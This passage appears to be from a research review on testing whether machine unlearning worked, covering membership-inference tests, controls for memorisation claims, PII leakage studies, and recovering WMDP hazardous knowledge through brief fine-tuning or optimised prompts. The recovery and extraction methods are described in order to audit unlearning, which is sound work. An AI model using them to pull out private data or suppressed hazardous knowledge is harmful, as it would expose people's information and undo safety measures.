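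The right target for an AUC isn't always 0.5, either. When Chen and colleagues deleted a whole class of images from CIFAR-10, the retrained reference model had an AUC of 0.26, which they attribute to a difference in difficulty between the training and test images. Two unlearning methods reached 0.50, but only because they had ruined the model, and its accuracy on the remaining classes fell from 94% to between 11% and 13%. A tester aiming for 0.5 would have chosen these two broken models over the reference. In a similar case from Lee and colleagues, plain gradient ascent scored 5.2 on the news articles, which is nearly a pass, after the model's knowledge of the kept articles had dropped to zero.

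### A separate test for each item

An AUC of 0.5 does not guarantee privacy, even with perfectly matched non-members. If half of 100 deleted texts have lower losses than every unseen text and the other half have higher losses than every unseen text, the AUC is exactly 0.5, but all 100 are identifiable. Something like this can happen in practice because unlearning works faster on some items than on others.

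Hayes and colleagues therefore distinguish population tests, which apply one rule to every item, from per-example tests, which build a separate rule for each item. Their per-example test, U-LiRA, adapts LiRA to unlearning. For each item, the tester trains some shadow models on the item and then applies unlearning to remove it, and trains other shadow models without it. The tester then compares the two groups as in LiRA.

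They trained 256 image classifiers on random halves of CIFAR-10. For each classifier, they ran each unlearning method on 40 different sets of 200 images, which gave 10,240 unlearned models per method. Before unlearning, the population test and U-LiRA were both right more than 78% of the time. After unlearning with the two strongest methods, SCRUB and a method that prunes the network, the population test's accuracy fell below 55%. Guessing would give 50%, so unlearning appeared nearly successful. But U-LiRA's advantage over guessing was two to three times as large as the population test's. If the population test were right 54% of the time, for example, U-LiRA would be right 58% to 62%.

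Hayes and colleagues also found this gap in a language model. They gave PaLM 2 extra training on 100 random strings, 100 invented private details such as a salary, and 100 false answers to ordinary questions, then tried to remove one group at a time with two simple methods. In the results they show for one method, U-LiRA's accuracy never fell below 80% on the private details or the false answers.

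Averages also hid harm to individual items. Every unlearning method made some of the deleted images easier to identify than before. One method did the same to nearly 70% of the images it was supposed to leave alone, so one person's deletion request could reduce the privacy of people who never made one.

The population test ranked the unlearning methods in much the same order as U-LiRA, so a developer choosing between two methods could use the population test, which needs less compute. But it was misleading about how much privacy each method provided, which is what a person who has asked for deletion would care about.

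In *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*, Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025) argue that U-LiRA still understates the leak, partly because it compares the unlearned model with retrained models that never went through unlearning. Unlearning can change a model's output even on items it never trained on. Their own test, RULI, therefore uses shadow models that never saw the item but did unlearn something else. RULI also estimates the shape of each distribution from the data instead of assuming a normal curve, an assumption that Hayes and colleagues say can fail.

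The second reason is the choice of items. U-LiRA's experiments used random images from one class, and most images are hard to identify even before unlearning. Naderloui and colleagues first ran LiRA to find images that the model had memorised strongly, then mixed these with well-protected images in the set to be deleted. They scored only the memorised ones. Here are the results for SCRUB on CIFAR-10, averaged over ten runs, with their own reimplementation of U-LiRA:

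| Test | Images scored | Accuracy | Hit rate at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-LiRA | Random, from one class | 53.75% | 1.13% |
| RULI | Random, from one class | 53.32% | 1.7% |
| U-LiRA | Strongly memorised | 62.8% | 8.6% |
| RULI | Strongly memorised | 65.5% | 11.8% |

Random guessing would give a hit rate of 1% here, so the first row suggests that SCRUB leaks almost nothing. Most of the difference between the first and last rows comes from changing the images, and a smaller part comes from the new test. With the pruning method, no combination had a hit rate above 1.6%, so the new test doesn't show substantial leakage for every method.

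RULI also tests whether the unlearned model's output on an item differs from a retrained model's. The pruning method had a hit rate of only 1.4% on the privacy test but 23.3% on this one. Someone who could query only the unlearned model would learn little about who had been in the training data. But the model still behaved differently from one that had never seen the deleted images, so the unlearning had failed when judged against the retrained model.

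### How much the scores depend on the sample

All these measures depend on which items the tester picks. In the table above, the unlearning method SCRUB has a hit rate of 1.13% or 8.6% on the same test, depending on the images chosen, so no single figure describes how much it leaks. Naderloui and colleagues argue that a privacy test should look for the worst case, which random samples hide. This is a good reason to test the most exposed items, but 11.8% then describes strongly memorised images, not the typical person who asks for deletion. A report should give both figures and say how the tester chose the items.

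Chance in training adds more variation. Hayes and colleagues produced 100 models that had trained on the same image and then unlearned it, differing only in the order of the data. U-LiRA's average confidence that the image had been in the training data was above 90%, yet it gave the wrong answer for ten of the models. An auditor who has only one model might have one of those ten. A negative result for a single record is therefore weak evidence that the record left no trace, even when the test is strong.

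Small samples also make these results less precise. Several of the RULI experiments used 250 deleted items and 250 non-members, so a 1% false-alarm rate means wrongly flagging two or three non-members. If a test raises two false alarms among 250 non-members, its true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 2.9%. With 100 texts of each kind, an AUC near 0.5 would have a margin of error of about ±0.08, or ±17 PrivLeak points when the reference AUC is 0.47. Scoring both models on the same texts cancels some of this error, but the 5-point band for a pass is still narrow, and the difference between EvoMU's 4.38 and GROM's −3.80 would mean little on a sample of that size.

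The most complete answer so far comes from Chen and colleagues, who compared their unlearned model with five retrained models instead of one. They also scored each retrained model against the other four to measure how much results vary when nothing has leaked. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, one test flagged 1.0% of the deleted images as training data in their model, 1.2% in the retrained reference and 78.4% in the original. In ten of twelve comparisons, their model fell within 1.5 standard deviations of the retrained ones. On a set of vehicle images, however, the hit rate was 1.56% for their model and 0.96% for the retrained models (standard deviation 0.19 points), and they don't claim equivalence there.

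Nobody has shown how to do this for a large language model trained from scratch. It would take several retrained references, and per-example tests would also need dozens of shadow models. Hayes and colleagues could run U-LiRA on PaLM 2 only because the deleted examples came from a short final round of training, which they repeated 20 times with the examples and 20 times without. Naderloui and colleagues tested text with GPT-2 small and Pythia-70m, both tiny by current standards. They reached hit rates of up to 54% at a 1% false-alarm rate on short word sequences, and they say that per-example tests may be impractical for production models. For those models, the only membership evidence available is often a reassuring population-level AUC, which is the kind of evidence Hayes and colleagues found to overstate privacy.

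## Showing that a model knows one particular fact or text

A membership test that works across thousands of texts can be nearly useless for a single text. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025) ran LiRA, the shadow-model test, on language models of up to 1 billion parameters. It beat guessing, but in practical settings its AUC stayed below 0.7. If the scores of seen and unseen texts were normally distributed with equal spread, an AUC of 0.7 would correspond to a d' of 0.74. A score equal to the seen texts' average would then be only 1.3 times as likely for a seen text as for an unseen one. Thousands of such scores would show that the model kept something from its training data, but a single score would barely change the odds that a particular text was in that data.

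A single right answer on a multiple-choice test is weak evidence for a similar reason. Suppose a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among four options. This is the usual correction for guessing, and it gives the following split for 100 questions:

| Score | Answers known | Lucky guesses | Share of right answers that are known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 60 | 10 | 86% |
| 40% | 20 | 20 | 50% |
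| 30% | 7 | 23 | 22% |

After unlearning has reduced a model's accuracy to 30%, more than three in four of its remaining right answers are lucky guesses, so a developer can't reliably use them to see which facts survived. Asking the same question again doesn't help much, because a model at a low temperature usually gives the same answer. The tester needs versions of the question on which a lucky guess would fail.

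### One question in all 24 orders

In *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) wanted to remove knowledge from a model with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks a model's internal activations into features, many of which respond to a recognisable topic. To be as sure as possible that the model had the knowledge to begin with, they kept only the WMDP biology questions that it answered correctly in all 24 possible orders of the four answer options. Gemma-2b-it, a small Google model, got 560 of the 1,273 questions right in the ordinary test (44.0%) but only 172 (13.5%) in all 24 orders.

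The correction for guessing would give about 322 known answers, so the 24-order rule is much stricter. Many of the other 150 are probably half-known, meaning that the model picks the right option in most orders, but not when it appears under a letter that the model tends not to pick.

The rule stops a model from passing by favoring one letter. The correct option appears at each letter in six of the 24 orders, so a model that always answers A is right in only six orders and fails. Such habits can appear during unlearning. Farrell and colleagues found that unlearning with RMU raised gemma-2b-it's share of A answers from 25% to 62%.

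Reordering the options does not remove habits that depend on their wording. O'Brien and colleagues found that the longest option is right 46% of the time, so a model that always picked it would pass about 586 questions, more than three times gemma-2b-it's total. A model with an arbitrary but steady preference for one of the four texts would pass a quarter of the questions, or about 318. The 24 answers to each question are therefore closer to one observation without position effects than to 24 separate ones. Fill-in-the-blank versions and screened questions deal with some of the remaining clues.

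The rule also prevents a model from appearing to forget when it hasn't. Suppose a tester kept all 560 questions that the model got right once. By the correction for guessing, about 238 of those answers were lucky guesses. If the tester reordered the options and asked the same model again, the model would get only about a quarter of the 238 right. Its score on the chosen questions would fall from 100% to about 68% without any unlearning.

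Farrell and colleagues suggest that a perfectly unlearned model should be right in at most six of the 24 orders of the answer options. On one question, they forced a single feature to a negative value, which made the model wrong in 19 orders and left it right in five. Across features and questions, the number of orders in which the answer flipped ranged from 2 to 24. A guesser would average six right, but six is too strict a limit for one question, since a model that guessed afresh in each order would exceed it 39% of the time.

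A low count also doesn't show what happened to the fact. In the one order of the answer options that Farrell and colleagues examined closely, the model moved nearly all its probability to one wrong option rather than starting to guess. They distinguish destroying a fact from replacing it with a false one, and are unsure which is easier or more desirable.

*OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for membership tests, includes a similar position control for single texts. In one test, a model must recognise an original text among four options. The tester places the original at A, B, C and D in turn, then takes either the mean or the minimum of the four probabilities. The minimum is closer to the 24-order rule because a single low probability sets the score. But the benchmark chooses between the mean and the minimum for each model and data set by tuning on a development set, so its scores are not always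 that strict.

### Comparing a text with texts the model never saw

A long passage is harder to guess than the answer to a four-option question, so a model that reproduces 50 tokens exactly has not done so by chance. But it may have predicted them without having memorised them, because much ordinary prose is predictable. *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) sets out a test that separates prediction from memorisation. Under this test, a model has memorised a training text if it gives the text an unusually high probability compared with texts that it cannot have memorised.

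The test has five steps:

1. Fix the whole procedure in advance, including the model, the prompt, the score and the false-alarm rate the tester will accept.
2. Score the candidate text. One possible score is the probability that the model, given the 50 tokens before a passage, continues with exactly the next 50.
3. Score N matched non-members, the controls, in the same way.
4. Compute p from the number of controls that score at least as high as the candidate.
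5. Claim memorisation only if p is at or below the preset level.

The formula for p is

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{controls scoring at least as high as the candidate}\}}{N + 1}$$

With 999 controls, four of which score at least as high as the candidate, p is 5/1,000, or 0.005. Both numbers in the fraction include the candidate itself. A tester can claim memorisation if they set the significance level at 1% beforehand, but not if they set it at 0.1%. If the candidate were just another unseen text, it would be equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so it would come in the top five 0.5% of the time. Ties raise p, so they count against the claim. With 999 controls, p can't fall below 0.001, so a stricter level requires more controls.

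In signal detection terms, the controls determine the criterion, and the preset level is the false-alarm rate averaged over the sets of controls a tester might have drawn. With 5,000 controls and a level of 0.1%, 95% of such sets give a cut-off whose true false-alarm rate is between about 0.03% and 0.2%.

As with other membership tests, the chance that the model has memorised the text depends on both the p-value and the share of tested texts that the model has seen. A p of 0.005 therefore does not mean a 99.5% chance that the model has memorised the text.

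The guarantee also applies to only one candidate at a time. A tester who runs 1,000 unseen texts at the 0.5% level should expect about five to pass, and the best-scoring one, picked afterwards, would be weak evidence in court. Cooper and colleagues calculate that 5,000 controls can hold the chance of any false claim to 5% across at most 250 candidates. Holding it to 0.1% across 5,000 candidates would take about five million controls.

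### What the controls changed on Wikipedia

Cooper and colleagues tried the test on OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public. They used 5,000 Wikipedia passages from entries dated between January 2021 and the model's training cut-off in December 2023 as members, and 5,000 passages from entries dated 2024 as controls. They gave the model 50 tokens of each passage and let it continue with its most probable token at every step.

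When they checked only the next ten tokens, the model reproduced 7.54% of the members exactly. Without controls, a tester would report all 377 of these passages as extracted training data. The same procedure flagged 1.84% of passages that the model never saw, which is the false-positive floor. Predictability alone would therefore produce about 24% of the apparent extractions (1.84/7.54), or about 92 passages, and the result doesn't show which ones.

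With 50 tokens, the model reproduced only 0.74% of the members and 0.04% of the controls. That 0.04% was a single control, which turned out to contain text from before the cut-off. Long matches are rarer than short ones but are much stronger evidence.

An exact match is a yes/no outcome, so it gives only one cut-off. Cooper and colleagues also scored each passage by its probability, which let them choose the false-alarm rate. At a rate of 0.1%, a ten-token continuation needs a probability above 0.95 to pass, because the model is nearly certain of so many continuations it hasn't seen. A 50-token continuation needs only about 0.000009, or roughly 79% per token on average. After subtracting the false-alarm rate, 1.06% of members passed with ten tokens and 2.64% with 50. The longer passages therefore supported more claims that the model knew a text, even though it reproduced fewer of them.

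These figures depend on the quality of the controls. Twelve of the 5,000 contained text from before the cut-off date. Removing them raised the share of members that passed at the strictest false-alarm level, about 0.02%, from 0.44% to 3.06%, again after subtracting false alarms. Contaminated controls make the test too strict. Poorly matched controls can make it too lenient, because if they are less predictable than the candidate for reasons unrelated to training, the passing threshold will be too low and the true false-alarm rate too high.

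Some researchers argue that extraction is poor evidence of memorisation, because models can also complete, word for word, passages that were not in their training data. Cooper and colleagues reply that the studies behind this argument did not remove near-copies of training text from their supposedly unseen passages. The controls also address much of the objection, because researchers using them do not claim memorisation when a procedure works equally well on unseen text.

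### "Repeat after me"

A high success rate on training text does not by itself show that a model has memorized it. In an extreme example, Cooper and colleagues asked the instruction-tuned OLMo 2 32B to repeat passages that they had pasted into the prompt. It repeated 70.1% of 3,000 training passages exactly, and 70.6% of 3,000 passages it had never seen, because it was copying from the prompt in both cases. Earlier work forbade such prompts. Matched controls make this ban unnecessary, because copying raises scores on the controls as much as on the candidates.

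A published method has a weakness similar to that prompt's. It searches for a string of tokens that makes a model produce a target sentence, and counts the sentence as memorised if the string is shorter than the sentence. With Llama 2 13B, Cooper and colleagues found a 14-token string for a famous 17-token line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. They also found a 22-token string for a 23-token remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model's training, so the method would wrongly count that remark as memorised.

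They had loosened the method's success rule, requiring an average probability of at least 90% per token instead of an exact match at every step. At exactly 90%, the model would produce Brunson's whole remark in only about 9% of attempts. The string also reused several of his words. The result shows that this kind of search needs controls, but one sentence tested under a looser rule doesn't discredit the original method.

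### Failing the test is not evidence of ignorance

At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, about 2.7% of the 50-token passages from the training data passed the test. The test supported no claim about the other 97%. Unseen passages fail 99.9% of the time, so a failure lowers the odds that a passage was in the training data by less than 3%.

Many of those passages may have left no usable trace, since models don't memorise all their training data. But the model may also have memorised a passage in a form that this prompt and score don't detect. Cooper and colleagues therefore allow only two outcomes, a claim of memorisation or no claim, so a developer can't use the lack of a claim as proof that unlearning worked.

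The share that passes also depends on the model. Cooper and colleagues repeated the experiment with cleaned controls and ordinary random sampling. At a false-alarm rate of about 0.08%, the calibrated rate was 2.74% for the OLMo 2 model with 7 billion parameters, 3.68% for the one with 13 billion and 3.70% for the one with 32 billion. At higher false-alarm rates, the largest model's rate was clearly higher than the others'. A failure on a small model is therefore poor evidence about a larger one trained on the same data.

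### Whole books

A copyright holder usually wants to know about one book, not a sample of passages. Cooper and colleagues paired each of four books from Llama 3.1's training data with a later book by the same author, published after the model's training cut-off. They scored every overlapping 50-token passage in each book. They then took the highest score in the later book, rounded it up to the next power of ten, and used that as the threshold for the earlier book.

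They first had to remove text in the later books that came from older works. *Sunrise on the Reaping*, for example, the control for *The Hunger Games*, quotes both that novel and Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven". Claude searched the web for the sources of high-scoring passages, and a person checked each one before removing it.

These are the results for the 70-billion-parameter model:

| Book in the training data | Cut-off | Share of the book above the cut-off | Share at least 100,000 times above it |
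|---|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | 10⁻²¹ | 68.5% | 55.6% |
| *The Hunger Games* | 10⁻²⁷ | 53.3% | 46.4% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | 10⁻²⁴ | 31.3% | 28.4% |

The fourth book, *Killer Instinct*, had only one passage above its cut-off of 10⁻²⁴, so a text in the training data is not necessarily memorised.

These cut-offs are so small because each is a product of 50 token probabilities. A passage at 10⁻²¹ has an average probability of about 38% per token, and one at 10⁻²⁷ about 29%. No unseen prose in the matching book reached that level.

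The book test has no guaranteed false-alarm rate, because its passages overlap and each cut-off depends on the single most predictable passage in one control book. A different control book might have given a higher cut-off. However, the last column of the table shows that raising the cut-offs a hundred-thousandfold lowers the memorised share by only 3 to 13 percentage points, and most of the memorised text remains.

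Users may still be unable to extract text that a model has memorised. If a passage has a probability of 10⁻²¹ per attempt, a user would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it once. At 1,000 attempts a second, this would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. The model has memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but random sampling would reproduce only 12.3% of the book within 100,000 attempts. Cooper and colleagues therefore propose calling a text "extractably memorized" only if it passes the comparison with controls and someone could realistically get the model to produce it.

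What counts as realistic depends on the method. A more systematic search, using about as much computation as 20 random samples per passage, recovered 10.4% of the book word for word. That included 1.8% of the book that 100,000 random samples would probably have missed.

### When the prompt gives the answer away

Email addresses and phone numbers are much shorter than 50 tokens, and a model can often infer them from the surrounding text. If a prompt names Anna Berg, a model that has never seen her address could still guess anna.berg@gmail.com.

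Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, measured how much of the answer is already in the prompt. They remove punctuation, find the longest run of characters that the prompt and the answer share, and divide its length by the length of the answer. For an email address, they score the parts before and after the @ sign separately, leaving out endings such as ".com", and average the two scores weighted by length. For example, suppose the prompt is "name: Anna Berg, email:" and the answer is "annaberg@gmail.com" (both invented). The prompt contains all eight letters of "annaberg" and, in the word "email", four of the five letters of "gmail", so the overlap is 12/13, or 0.92.

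One study tested three models on about 49,000 records in 32 languages. Each record contained a name, an email address and a phone number from the models' public training data. In the main experiment, the prompt was the 100 tokens before the email address or phone number in the original document. The largest model, mGPT3-13B, correctly completed 527 email addresses (1.08%) and 118 phone numbers (0.23%).

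Most of those successes had strong cues. The average overlap was 0.90 for the email addresses the model got right and 0.50 for the ones it got wrong. For phone numbers, the averages were 0.85 and 0.18. Many of the correct phone numbers followed a fax number or extension that differed by only a digit or two, and half of them came from French documents, which had many near-duplicates. When Luo and colleagues kept only prompts with an overlap below 0.5, the success rate for email addresses fell close to zero.

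A low-overlap rule always excludes someone whose address is simply their name, even if the model did memorise the address, so Luo and colleagues' comparison with unseen records is more convincing. They collected 16,826 records whose email addresses were not in the training data and found that, at the same level of overlap, the model completed them about as often as the ones it had trained on. As with Cooper and colleagues' controls, if the success rate doesn't depend on whether the model saw the record, success is no evidence that it did.

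The results for prompts that gave only a person's details, without the original document, support the same conclusion. The largest model recovered 0.06% of email addresses across these prompts. Of its 172 successes, 143 were Gmail addresses, most built from the person's name. The few correct phone numbers were all in Russian, and in each case the prompt included an email address that contained the digits.

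Luo and colleagues conclude that earlier studies greatly overestimated leakage. Their results support this well for averages, but an average close to zero doesn't rule out memorisation of some individuals' details. They write that correct phone numbers appear only when the overlap is high, yet their results by language include one English number with an overlap of 0.20 and one Swedish number with 0.33. The results also include a Belarusian email address with no overlap. A model is very unlikely to guess most of a phone number, so these cases are the study's best evidence of memorisation, unless they were placeholders or widely published contact details.

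A similar doubt applies to the experiment without cues, in which the models listed email addresses or phone numbers. Only 0.28% of the largest model's phone numbers were real, which Luo and colleagues call negligible, but that is still 2,074 numbers. Some random strings of digits will be real phone numbers, and without knowing how many, a reader can't tell whether 2,074 is more than chance would give.

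All three models are old, and the largest has 13 billion parameters. Luo and colleagues also didn't test data that a model learns in later training, such as a company's own customer records.

### Tests that teach the model

Testers often check whether unlearning worked by trying to bring the knowledge back, either with a little extra training or with a specially optimised prompt. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* that the test itself may supply the knowledge, so a recovered answer doesn't prove that the model still had it.

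Their clearest experiment uses TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors. They wrote ten multiple-choice questions for each of its 200 authors, then trained Phi-1.5 on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions and tested it on the rest. Phi-1.5 was released before the benchmark existed, so it had no knowledge of these authors to recover. Accuracy on the held-out questions still rose significantly, although facts about one invented person shouldn't help with questions about another. The questions must therefore share patterns that a model can learn. If an unlearned model improved similarly after extra training, a tester could easily mistake the gain for surviving knowledge.

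The amount of extra training matters, though. Feng and colleagues cite an earlier result for Zephyr-7B after unlearning with RMU. Training on five samples of material the model was supposed to keep raised its WMDP biology score from 29.9% to 62.4%, close to the original model's 64.4%. Five samples can hardly teach hundreds of answers, so most of the 32-point gain is probably knowledge that unlearning had suppressed, although the model might also have relearned how to handle the format.

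Feng and colleagues' argument about optimised prompts is weaker. An earlier study used a 100-token prompt to raise an unlearned model's accuracy on the biology questions to nearly 55%. They calculate that specifying that many right answers takes about 1,430 bits and that 100 tokens can carry about 1,500, so the prompt has room for the answers. But the search that produced the prompt used fewer than ten questions, whose answers amount to less than 20 bits, so it is hard to see how the prompt could contain the answers to the others.

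To support the argument, they trained a copy of Llama-3.2-1B on the test questions until it had memorised them, then used seven of the questions to optimise a prompt on that copy. When they gave the prompt to the original model, its score rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. In this case, the answers could have entered the prompt through the copy, or the prompt may just have made the original model better at multiple-choice questions. Either way, the original model had never gone through unlearning, so a prompt can raise a score by about 14 points without recovering removed knowledge.

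The format also affects what a test seems to recover. With an optimised prompt, accuracy on the biology questions was 53.9% when the tester took the most probable answer letter, but 26.3% when the tester checked what the model wrote. Extra training likewise restored the letter-based scores to about the original level, but not the scores based on the probability of each answer's text, especially for models unlearned with NPO.

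Feng and colleagues propose two principles. The first, minimal information injection, is that a test should add as little information to the model as possible. The second, downstream task awareness, is that it should reflect the ways people will actually use the model, including open-ended questions. They also make three recommendations:

- Testers should state how much information their method could have added, and work within a fixed budget.
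- They should report results in several formats, because a model that reveals a fact in any of them has not unlearned it.
- They should use tests of memorisation as a high bar. If a model still passes one after unlearning, the unlearning failed. If it doesn't pass, the result is inconclusive.

The first recommendation is sensible, but Feng and colleagues admit that it is hard to follow because nobody has a good measure of how much a model takes from a prompt or a training sample. The third depends on which memorisation test the tester uses. Feng and colleagues use the search for short strings, but Cooper and colleagues, using a looser success rule, also got this method to succeed on a sentence written after the model's training. A positive result is strong evidence only if the same search fails on comparable unseen sentences.

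A tester can separate recovery from teaching without measuring bits, as the TOFU experiment shows. Feng and colleagues ran the recovery procedure on a model that had never learned the material. Its gain shows how much a model can learn from the procedure itself, so only a larger gain in the model that had undergone unlearning would point to knowledge that survived.

### Hazardous facts

Some of these methods work unchanged for hazardous facts. Farrell and colleagues applied the 24-order rule to WMDP, and many of Feng and colleagues' experiments used WMDP's biology questions. Luo and colleagues' measure of overlap would also detect a question that contains part of its answer.

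Cooper and colleagues' test is much harder to apply to facts than to texts, because it needs matched non-members. A tester can search the training data for a text's fixed wording and find similar texts from after the cut-off, but a fact can be worded in thousands of ways. Its matched non-member would be an equally obscure fact of the same kind that no training document states and that the model can't infer from its training data. Recent discoveries are the obvious candidates, but they match settled knowledge poorly, because textbooks repeat settled knowledge and it often follows from other facts. Cooper and colleagues meet the same difficulty with Sherlock Holmes, since there can be no new Arthur Conan Doyle stories to serve as controls. They suggest using a looser match, such as other unseen mysteries, and saying so, but even a loose match is hard to find for hazardous facts.

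False statements are much easier to produce. They can show that the model prefers a true answer to a particular false one, but not how probable the true answer would be for a model that had never learned it. The result also depends heavily on which false statements the tester chooses, as Cacioli found when he used models' own mistakes as the false statements.

A tester can instead keep the question and change the model, as O'Brien and colleagues did when they trained models on filtered data. This gives a good baseline for a large set of questions. But for a single question, each filtered model gives only one right or wrong answer, or one probability, so a reliable baseline would require training many models from scratch.

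It is also less clear what the baseline should remove when the fact is hazardous. For a patient's record or a novel, the auditor wants to know whether the model retained that particular text, so anything the model could have predicted without retaining it is a false alarm. A hazardous fact, however, is dangerous whether the model memorised it or worked it out from general chemistry. The tester still has to rule out lucky guesses, clues in the options and information that the test supplied, but not the model's ability to reason out the answer.

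Which error is worse also depends on the purpose of the test. Cooper and colleagues choose a very low false-alarm rate because researchers in their field regard a false claim of memorisation as worse than a missed case. For a developer deciding whether to release a model, missing hazardous knowledge is usually the worse mistake. A test that misses 97% of known training passages is a reasonable way to prove that a model memorised a particular page, but a very poor way to show that a model is safe to release.
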